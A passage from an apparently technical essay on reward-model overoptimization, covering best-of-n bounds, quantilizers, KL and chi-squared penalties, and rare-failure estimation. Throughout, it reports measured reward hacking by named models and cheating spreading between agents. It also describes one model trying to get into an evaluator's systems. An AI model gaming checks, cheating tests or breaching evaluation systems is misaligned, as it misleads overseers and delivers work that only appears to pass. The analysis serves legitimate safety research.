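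The measurements also apply only to the candidates the researchers sampled. Starling's scores looked different on random tokens than on Llama's responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but that the upper tail grows heavier when someone trains a language model to exploit them. A light tail on ordinary responses is therefore good evidence about best-of-n selection from similar responses, as long as n is not much larger than the number of responses sampled, but much weaker evidence about a search that changes the distribution of its candidates.

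### Measuring errors directly

The obvious remedy is to compare each score with the candidate's true value and examine the differences. Few researchers have done this to study the tail, partly because the common measures of a reward model's quality are averages. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) names ranking accuracy and mean squared error as standard measures. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. Errors on one response in 100,000 barely change ranking accuracy, however large they are, but a search over a million responses would find about ten of them.

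The usual training method doesn't control the size of errors either. It adjusts the reward model's scores on pairs of responses so that the preferred response tends to score higher. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), this doesn't guarantee that scores are close to true values. The paper's example has two groups of responses that the training data rarely or never compare with each other. The model can learn the correct ranking within each group but have little information about which group is better, or by how much. If it misjudges the gap between the groups, every response in one group receives roughly the same undeserved bonus, much like the fault of fixed size discussed earlier.

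Subtracting one score from another also requires a common scale. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) compares three reward models with human judgments of article summaries. The scores from one model, ArmoRM, have a standard deviation of only 0.022, so subtracting a rating out of five stars from such a score would leave little more than the negative of the rating. Researchers must first convert the scores to the human scale, and a conversion that works for typical summaries may not work for the highest-scoring ones.

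That paper forecasts how much human ratings will improve under modest selection, using a correction that combines a tail term and a skewness term. It doesn't summarize the errors with a tail exponent. The coefficients apply to one combination of reward model, human target, candidate set and context, and the paper stresses that they are not a fixed property of the reward model. A developer would therefore have to measure them again after changing the assistant, even if the reward model stayed the same.

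Using a gold model is cheaper than asking people. Aouad and colleagues have gold and proxy scores for the same 8,192 responses to each prompt, which is enough to study differences as rare as about one in a thousand. But the comparison shows only where the two models disagree, so if both overrate confident nonsense, it misses that error.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model mainly needs to be accurate about the best responses. In its analysis, a model that correctly ranks the top 10 percent and misgrades the rest supports training almost as well as a perfect one. But that misgrading only reverses the order within the lower 90 percent, so none of those responses outscores one in the top 10 percent. The errors that ruin a large search lift bad responses to the top. To find them, a developer has to check the responses that score highest, whatever their true quality.

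Estimating the error tail directly would be expensive. To estimate ξ for the errors to within about 0.2, the developer of the coding assistant would need around 100 errors above the threshold. If only the largest 1 percent of errors exceed the threshold, people would have to assess 10,000 randomly chosen programs. Their occasional mistakes would count as errors by the scorer unless several people assessed each program.

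## What does a limit on the number of candidates guarantee?

The tails of a scorer's errors are hard to measure, but limiting the number of candidates gives one guarantee that holds whatever those tails are. If an unselected program has probability p of having some property, such as deleting the customer list or cheating on the tests, then the highest-scoring of n programs has it with probability at most n × p. This is the strongest form of the bounded-search objection because it assumes nothing about the scorer.

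### The n-times bound

The winner is one of the n candidates, so it can have the property only if at least one candidate has it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. Each candidate has the property with probability p, so the winner has it with probability at most np. This argument doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds when errors are heavy-tailed, when they depend on the candidate, and even when someone has built the scorer to prefer programs that delete the list.

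If the draws are independent, the exact chance that at least one candidate has the property is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Base rate p | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one program in a million is disastrous, a search over a thousand programs is reassuring, because each choice has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being disastrous. But a search over a hundred programs will probably include a flaw that occurs in one program out of a hundred. The bound np is then 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

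The same arithmetic applies to the bet about pictures of faces, in which someone keeps the top five of 10,000 generated images. If one image in 2^15 fools the classifier, a search has a 26 percent chance of generating at least one such image. If the rate is one in 2^50, about one search in 100 billion generates one.

Whether the risk comes close to np depends on how the scorer rates the harmful candidates. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor by which best-of-n selection changes the probability of a candidate with score u. When scores have no ties, it is n × F(u)^(n−1), where F(u) is the share of candidates that score u or less before selection. The factor is close to n only for candidates with the highest scores, including programs that reach those scores by cheating. In a search over a hundred programs, it is about 37 for a program at the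 99th percentile of scores and 0.003 for one at the 90th. A program that deletes the customer list but only reaches the 90th percentile is therefore more than 300 times less likely to be submitted than to be written in a single attempt.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor built the same kind of limit into a rule for making decisions. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper in *New paper* (2015), which suggests a base distribution that weights each action by the probability that a person would take it.

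A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of actions makes each of them 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution and gives every other action probability zero. So if each action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Choosing from the top 10 percent does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. Suppose one person in a billion would fill a cauldron by building self-copying refillers. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent of human plans would then choose the refillers with probability at most one in ten million, even if they had the highest score.

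A developer can get the same protection from a large search. Suppose the coding assistant writes 10,000 programs and submits one of the top 100 at random. On average, 10,000p of the programs are harmful, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being submitted, so the risk is at most 100p. If the assistant submitted the best program instead, the risk could be as high as 10,000p. For a given p, the bound depends only on the fraction of programs eligible for submission, which is 1 in 100 in the first case and 1 in 10,000 in the second.

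*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other rule does better in the worst case. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the rule's expected harm would exceed the quantilizer's limit. Among rules that stay within the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

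The guarantee gets weaker as selection gets stricter. The table assumes that scores are standard normal and that actions from the base distribution have an average hidden cost of 0.01. The last column gives the lowest average true value the quantilizer can have.

| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Highest possible average cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
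| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Each tenfold tightening of the selection multiplies the greatest possible harm by ten but adds less and less to the score, so moderate selection has the best guarantee here. The actual harm may be far below this limit, because it reaches the limit only if all the harmful actions are among those with the top scores.

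Carey also describes two situations where quantilizers are the wrong choice. If no action can do more than a small amount of hidden harm, an agent might as well take the top-scoring action, since it can't lose more than that amount. If actions can also have enormous hidden benefits, avoiding the low-scoring ones could lose those benefits, and only imitating the base distribution comes with a guarantee. Carey considers it an open question whether any important real task meets the conditions for quantilizing.

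Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a similar conclusion about moderate selection for language models in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They assume that the reward model rarely misranks two typical responses. Best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n then does as well as any method at producing responses that beat a typical one, but it can still favour bad responses if n is too large. They propose a variant that penalizes responses the language model would be unlikely to write, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

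### How often models exploit the scorer without any selection

These guarantees are useful only if p is small. Evaluators have measured how often recent models exploit flaws in tests or scoring code when nobody selects among their attempts. The rates range from less than 1 percent to 100 percent of runs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

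*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that no correct program could pass them, which makes every pass a cheat. With one expected answer changed per task, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of short programming problems and 76 percent of tasks from SWE-bench. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. Under the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33 percent of the time.

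The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether AI models tried forbidden shortcuts in its tests of hacking skill. All five models it analysed did, at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

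A model's cheating rate can also differ between kinds of task. In Anthropic's own tests, which *Reward Hacking* summarizes, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems and 13.3 percent of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer. A prompt against cheating lowered these rates to 20.0 and 3.8 percent.

The next table shows what some of these rates would mean for a search if every task had the same rate and the draws were independent.

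| Model and tasks | Rate per run | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HCAST | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5, altered short problems | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Mythos Preview, AISI hacking tests | 7.8% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AISI hacking tests | 14.1% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5, altered SWE-bench tasks | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real rates vary between tasks, which makes the risk grow more slowly than this. In the extreme case, o3 might always cheat on 0.7 percent of tasks and never on the rest, so the chance of a cheat would be 0.7 percent for any number of candidates. A developer needs many runs of each task, not just an average over tasks, to predict the effect of a larger search. The METR and AISI figures also include failed attempts to cheat, which usually gain no points, so a search wouldn't select them.

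Even so, these rates are much too high for the bound to be useful in large searches. With a thousand candidates, the bound guarantees a risk of at most 1 percent only if p is at most 1 in 100,000, and the lowest rate in the table is 700 times that.

Cheating in ordinary use is harder to measure than cheating on tests. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classified nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe cases (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

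A developer can't assume that the next model will have a lower rate. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and the studies Rogero surveyed have conflicting results on whether there is one. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

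Most of these exploits did little damage, and drastic outcomes could be far rarer. AISI describes one serious incident, in which a configuration mistake had made a hacking task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, and measuring a rate of one in a billion requires more than ordinary sampling. For outcomes this rare, the n-times bound gives strong protection.

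### Exploits on the first draw

A model that can read the scoring code, or guess how it works, can plan an exploit from the start. The bounded-search objection assumes instead that exploits are rare accidents that only a very large search would find, which is plausible for a generator that has no information about the scorer.

METR tested this on a task that asks for a faster version of a training script. It ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts and checked whether the first response described a plan to exploit the scoring. The first response did so in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 95 percent when it asked for methods the designer probably intended, and 70 percent when it said that the code would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences could be due to chance, but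 such plans were common with every prompt. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

Some newer models also recognize more often that they are being tested. Snorkel (2026), a company that maintains a coding benchmark, found signs of this in 49 percent of trials with Claude Fable 5, compared with 16.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2 percent for GPT-5.5. These signs tended to appear when the agent was looking for exploits, such as a leaked solution. Recognizing a test makes an exploit easier to plan, though it isn't cheating in itself.

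Training can raise p before the search begins. If an exploit earns a high score during training, the model becomes more likely to use it again, as Rogero explains. The base distribution then partly results from an earlier search that may have been far larger than n. The n-times bound still holds, but it compares the winner with a model that already cheats. A quantilizer has the same weakness. If 7 percent of the programs in its base distribution cheat and get the highest scores, every program in the top 1 percent cheats.

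In these cases, lowering p helps more than lowering n. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask a person for help when a task looked impossible. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Limiting the number of candidates could not have brought GPT-5's rate below 54 percent, since that was its chance of cheating on a single draw. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

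### When candidates influence each other

The bound np holds whenever each draw has probability p of being bad, even if the draws aren't independent. If an ambiguous instruction made all of the assistant's programs cheat on one task in a hundred and none cheat on the others, a search of any size would contain a cheat on 1 percent of tasks. Here correlation makes a large search safer than it would be with independent draws. The bound fails when one candidate raises the probability that later candidates are bad.

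*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strongly this can happen between AI agents. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test, under instructions not to cheat. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

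Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. That rate, 34 percent, is about five times the rate for agents working alone. Vaid suggests that an accepted label acts as permission and that the program itself provides a method for cheating. A developer who shows rejected candidates to later agents therefore can't rely on a p measured on agents who weren't shown any.

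Suppose 100 agents work on the same problem in turn, and an automatic check accepts any cheat. If they work separately and 7 percent cheat, there will be 7 cheats on average. If they can read each other's work, and the rate rises to 94 percent after the first accepted cheat, the average is about 82. When the 100 programs are candidates in a single search, sharing work does little extra damage, because separate agents would almost certainly have produced at least one cheat too. But if each agent submits its program to a different customer, sharing work means that about 82 customers on average get a cheating program instead of 7.

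Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater. Each agent could read the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

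Cheating did not spread in every case. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Fresh agents that took over a new problem with only a predecessor's written notes cheated at similar rates whether the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat (39 percent) or not (32 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, and reported the faulty test each time. By the 3/n rule, its true rate in that setting could be as high as 3.6 percent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in real use.

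### Many uses of the same system

The bound applies to a single choice, but companies use a successful system many times. If the assistant makes m choices with n candidates each, the expected number of harmful winners is at most m × n × p. If p is one in a million and each choice has a thousand candidates, the risk per choice is at most 0.1 percent. If the scorer always gives a flawed program the highest score, a thousand independent choices produce at least one harmful winner 63 percent of the time, and a million choices produce about a thousand harmful winners.

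A small n doesn't help much if m is large. A system that makes a billion choices without any selection would produce about a thousand programs with the one-in-a-million flaw. Wei Dai's argument about dangerous ideas in a whole society uses the same multiplication.

The acceptable risk depends on whether people can undo the harm. If the flaw makes a program crash, a thousand crashes in a million uses may be tolerable, and the developer can fix the flaw after the first few. If a single harmful choice is irreversible, the risk to limit is the chance of making even one over the life of the system. Suppose the assistant makes a million choices a day, each from a thousand programs, for a total of about 365 billion programs a year. The bound would keep the yearly risk below 1 percent only if p were below about 1 in 36 trillion.

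Dependence between uses doesn't change the expected number of harmful winners, but it can hide the problem. Suppose the assistant makes a thousand choices a day and causes one harmful outcome a day on average. If the failures are independent, about 63 percent of days have at least one, so the developer soon notices. If the failures have a common cause that affects every choice on one day in a thousand, the developer will probably see nothing wrong for more than a year and then see a thousand failures in a single day. Copies of a single model share their flaws, so this pattern is a real possibility.

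Using the product m × n × p also assumes that the choices are separate and that p is the same each time. If each choice changes the situation for the next, a series of ordinary steps can lead to an outcome that would be extremely rare without selection. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, so limiting each decision isn't enough to limit the outcome of a long series of them.

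## What does a limit on how far training moves a model guarantee?

A developer can also use the scorer to train the coding assistant to write high-scoring programs on the first attempt. Training changes the base distribution, so there is no fixed n to limit. Developers instead limit how far the trained model's distribution moves from the original, and usually measure that distance with KL divergence.

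### KL divergence as a penalty

If the original model writes response x with probability Q(x) and the trained model writes it with probability P(x), the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed a response's probability, averaged over the trained model's responses. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's programs cheat, and training raises this to 50 percent without changing the mix of programs within either group. Cheating programs become 50 times as likely and honest ones about half as likely, so the divergence is 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If training made the assistant always cheat, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

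In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model against a reward model learned from human preferences. They try to maximize

average score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most practical implementations use KL divergence for this. If a best model exists, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(U/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

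Best-of-n selection moves the distribution too. As noted earlier, a candidate that outscores a share u of the base distribution becomes nu^(n−1) times as likely when scores are continuous, so the divergence is

∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 1.4 nats for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million. For language models it is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely responses, even an unlimited search can't produce a divergence above ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ties also cap the divergence. When 2.98 percent of programs pass the tests and the assistant picks a passing one at random, the divergence never exceeds about 3.5 nats.

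*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to scorers that give several responses the same score. The formula is nearly exact when scores don't tie and the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in n attempts.

### The ceiling for normal scores

If scores are normal with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove this with an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

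E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

Multiplying Q by e^f and rescaling the result gives a third distribution. The KL divergence of P from that distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds.

Now let f be t(U − μ), where μ is the original average score and t is any positive number. For normal scores, the last term is t²σ²/2, so dividing by t gives

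E_P[U] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This bound can't be lowered, because shifting the whole normal distribution up by σ√(2K) reaches it with a KL divergence of exactly K nats.

A search over a thousand candidates shifts the output distribution by 5.9 nats, and the ceiling for a shift of that size is 3.44 standard deviations. The search achieves 3.24, so no training method limited to the same shift could do much better on normally distributed scores. Mroueh shows that the ceiling also holds for other scores with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that somewhat heavier but still light tails add a term proportional to K. The square-root growth matches what Gao and colleagues measured for proxy scores.

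The same argument limits how much damage training can do. If true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, training within K nats can't lower its average by more than √(2K), however bad the scorer is. The limit is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and 3.44 at 5.9 nats, which is large enough to allow a very bad model.

### Theorems 1 and 2: heavy and light tails

The proof of the ceiling fails for heavy-tailed scores, because the average of e^(tU) is then infinite for every positive t. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that no ceiling exists when the original scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any KL budget, however small, and any chosen level, some distribution within the budget has an average score above that level.

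The construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t and scales down everything else to compensate. Scores above t average more than t, so the overall average rises by roughly c or more. The cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/Pr(U > t)).

If the score is exponential with mean 1, the logarithm equals the threshold t, so the required KL divergence stays near c however high t is. The logarithm grows only like ln t for a power law, so the required divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

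A score that exceeds x with probability x^(−3), for x of at least 1, has a mean of 1.5. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion draws and average 1,500. Moving 0.5 percent of the probability to scores above 1,000 raises the mean by 0.005 × 1,498.5, or about 7.5. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then 0.005 ln(0.005/10^(−9)) + 0.995 ln 0.995, or about 0.07 nats. With the same KL divergence, the mean of a normal score with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by at most 0.38.

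Best-of-300 selection also raises the power-law mean by about 7.5 points, but it takes a KL divergence of 4.7 nats. Raising the threshold reduces the divergence needed even further. Moving five millionths of the probability above a score of one million adds the same 7.5 points with about 0.00014 nats. A strong KL penalty doesn't prevent this either. Moving probability above 1,000 adds more to the mean score than the penalty subtracts for any β below about 100, and for a larger β there is always a higher threshold where the gain exceeds the penalty.

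Under Theorem 2, if the original distribution is light-tailed, a KL budget limits how much the mean can change, and that limit goes to zero with the budget. Kwa and colleagues apply this to true value in the case where errors make the score heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed. As the divergence goes to zero, the average score can grow without limit, but average true value returns to that of the original model. In the power-law example, a normally distributed true value with standard deviation 1 could rise or fall by at most 0.38 while the score rises by 7.5.

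Theorem 1 also applies to losses. If the harm from bad programs follows a power law, as it might when some destroy irreplaceable data, even a tiny KL budget allows enormous average harm. The limit on damage therefore depends on the lower tail of true value, which we can't determine from the scores.

### Theorems 3 and 4: language models and light-tailed errors

The first two theorems are about distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. It multiplies the probability of every complete response that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. The new model gives each next token its probability under this new distribution, given the text so far. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the models is no larger than the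 divergence between their score distributions.

If response length is limited, there are only finitely many possible responses, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a model, or that a real network could represent it.

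Theorem 4 assumes that true value and error are both light-tailed and that true value has no upper limit. It concludes that the average true value of the best penalized model grows without limit as β goes to zero. The published statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion says the theorem needs it. The weight e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), and when value and error are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of true value. Weakening the penalty therefore shifts probability toward responses with ever higher true value.

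The theorem requires slightly more than light tails. If errors are exponential with mean 1 and β is 1 or less, a model can raise the penalized score without limit through errors alone, so no best model exists. Normal errors avoid this problem, but even they can lead to a lower true value if they are not independent of it. In the earlier example where the scorer tends to overrate bad programs, true value has variance 1, error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The best-scoring model within 5.9 nats of the original then has an average true value 1.2 below the original's.

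Theorems 5 and 6 draw a similar line between heavy and light tails for selection above a threshold.

### A KL limit and a search limit are different protections

Theorem 1 proves that a bad model exists even within a very small limit on how far training moves the original model. To produce it, training has to find the responses that score above 1,000, and a run that scored a million of the original model's responses would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. Training that learns from moderately high scores could be more likely to reach them.

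If the language model produced the best input found for the Starling reward model 1 percent of the time, the gain would be only about 0.02 points and would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

Kwa and colleagues say that the low-KL models in their proofs are only one family of high-scoring models. Under an ordinary penalty, they think the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which may let true value grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it cheats and how extreme its cheating is. More extreme cheating raises the score, and the AI can stay under the cap by cheating less often or by giving up quality. Once the average score is very high, giving up quality matters less, so they expect true value to end up near the original model's.

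Best-of-n selection can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. A KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of that factor. In the power-law example, the factor is five million for scores above 1,000. Any method that keeps the factor at or below n has a KL divergence of at most ln n nats, so a search limit implies a KL limit, but not the reverse.

The table compares two arrangements with the same divergence. If a property has base rate p, a model within K nats can have it with any probability q for which q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is at most K.

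| Base rate of the property | Best of 1,000 candidates, at most | Any model within 5.9 nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 32% |

A developer who finds best-of-1,000 selection safe can't assume that a trained model with the same KL divergence is safe. For disasters that are very rare in the original model, a limit on KL divergence adds little protection, and safety depends mostly on training never finding them.

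One advantage of a KL limit is that it holds however good the search is. Even an optimizer that finds the best model within 5.9 nats can't raise a normally distributed score by more than 3.44 standard deviations.

### How much movement the preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how large the KL budget should be, given the M comparisons that trained the reward model. In their model, the true values of possible responses are independent and normal, and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. They prove that the gain in average true value is at most

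σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the ceiling proved above. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the developer in effect chooses the best of about 2pM normal draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound.

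They advise letting K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the two parts of the bound are equal at 6.4 nats, which is about how far best-of-1,600 selection moves a model. But p is a stylized measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts, and developers can't observe it directly. The advice therefore describes how K should grow with more data but doesn't give a value to use. In their theoretical model, a larger K is never harmful if the reward model is ideal, so the warning about overoptimization rests on experience with imperfect reward models.

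To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then ran best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M, so returns clearly diminish as data grow. The exact form is less certain, because a curve based on ln M reached 0.990 and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin.

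The researchers chose the best n after seeing the gold scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether their rule would have picked a good budget in advance. They also simulated penalized training by reweighting a fixed set of responses. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers propose replacing KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² over the original model's responses. Because of the squaring, multiplying any response's probability by a very large factor adds a lot to the divergence, even if the trained model rarely writes that response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a chi-squared limit of C changes the mean of any score with standard deviation σ by at most σ√C. This bound holds for any score with finite variance, including one that follows a power law with exponent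 3. With an exponent below 2, the variance is infinite and the construction in Theorem 1 also works under a chi-squared limit.

Mroueh's formula gives best-of-n selection a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 499 for a thousand candidates. A model within that limit could produce outputs with a one-in-a-billion property at most 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the matching KL limit. But 0.07 percent is still about 700 times the probability of getting such an output from best-of-n selection itself.

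*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares using a KL penalty alone with adding a chi-squared penalty, for rewards between 0 and R. With the KL penalty alone, the best model can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was before training. Adding the chi-squared penalty, defined in the paper with an extra factor of ½, reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β, apart from constant factors. If R/β is 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

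*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* studies a wider family, the Rényi divergences. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + C), where C is the chi-squared divergence. Limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite when the score's tail is no heavier than a stretched exponential's. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold scores better aligned than KL penalties did.

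Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about true value that assumes neither independence nor light tails. If score and true value have correlation r under the original model, then in units of their own standard deviations,

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²)C)).

If scores are normally distributed and the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, picking the best of ten candidates is guaranteed to raise average true value by at least 0.71 standard deviations. With a hundred candidates, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

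In an experiment with a language model, the best chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94 over five runs, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. The original model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty gave 9.16. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

What the penalty measured mattered much more. Another task simulated an agent giving insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single decision, but it can eventually take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual decisions gave a true reward no better than the original agent's, with either kind of divergence. Penalizing changes in how often the agent reached each combination of patient state and dose reduced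 the losses by about a third.

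## How are one-in-a-billion failures found with few trials?

Limiting candidates or training protects against a disastrous program only if the original model very rarely writes one. A developer who relies on either limit needs to know whether the base rate is one in a million or one in a billion, and ordinary testing can't tell these apart. Statistical methods can estimate such rates from a few thousand trials or fewer by making the failure common. They therefore also show how quickly a search can reach rare outcomes when it doesn't draw independently from the original distribution.

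### The cost of plain sampling

If N independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. This is because N trials with failure probability p all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small, which is 5 percent when Np is about 3. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more trials. N trials produce Np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Np), so estimating the rate to within 10 percent takes about 100 failures. A standard normal draw exceeds 6 with a probability of 0.99 in a billion, so estimating that probability to within 10 percent takes about 10^11 draws.

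Small tests of language models miss many failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Even if all 10,000 answers to a request were harmless, the model's true rate of harmful answers to that request could still be 3 in 10,000.

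### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. To estimate the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds 6:

1. Draw from a normal distribution centred on 6, so that about half the draws exceed 6.
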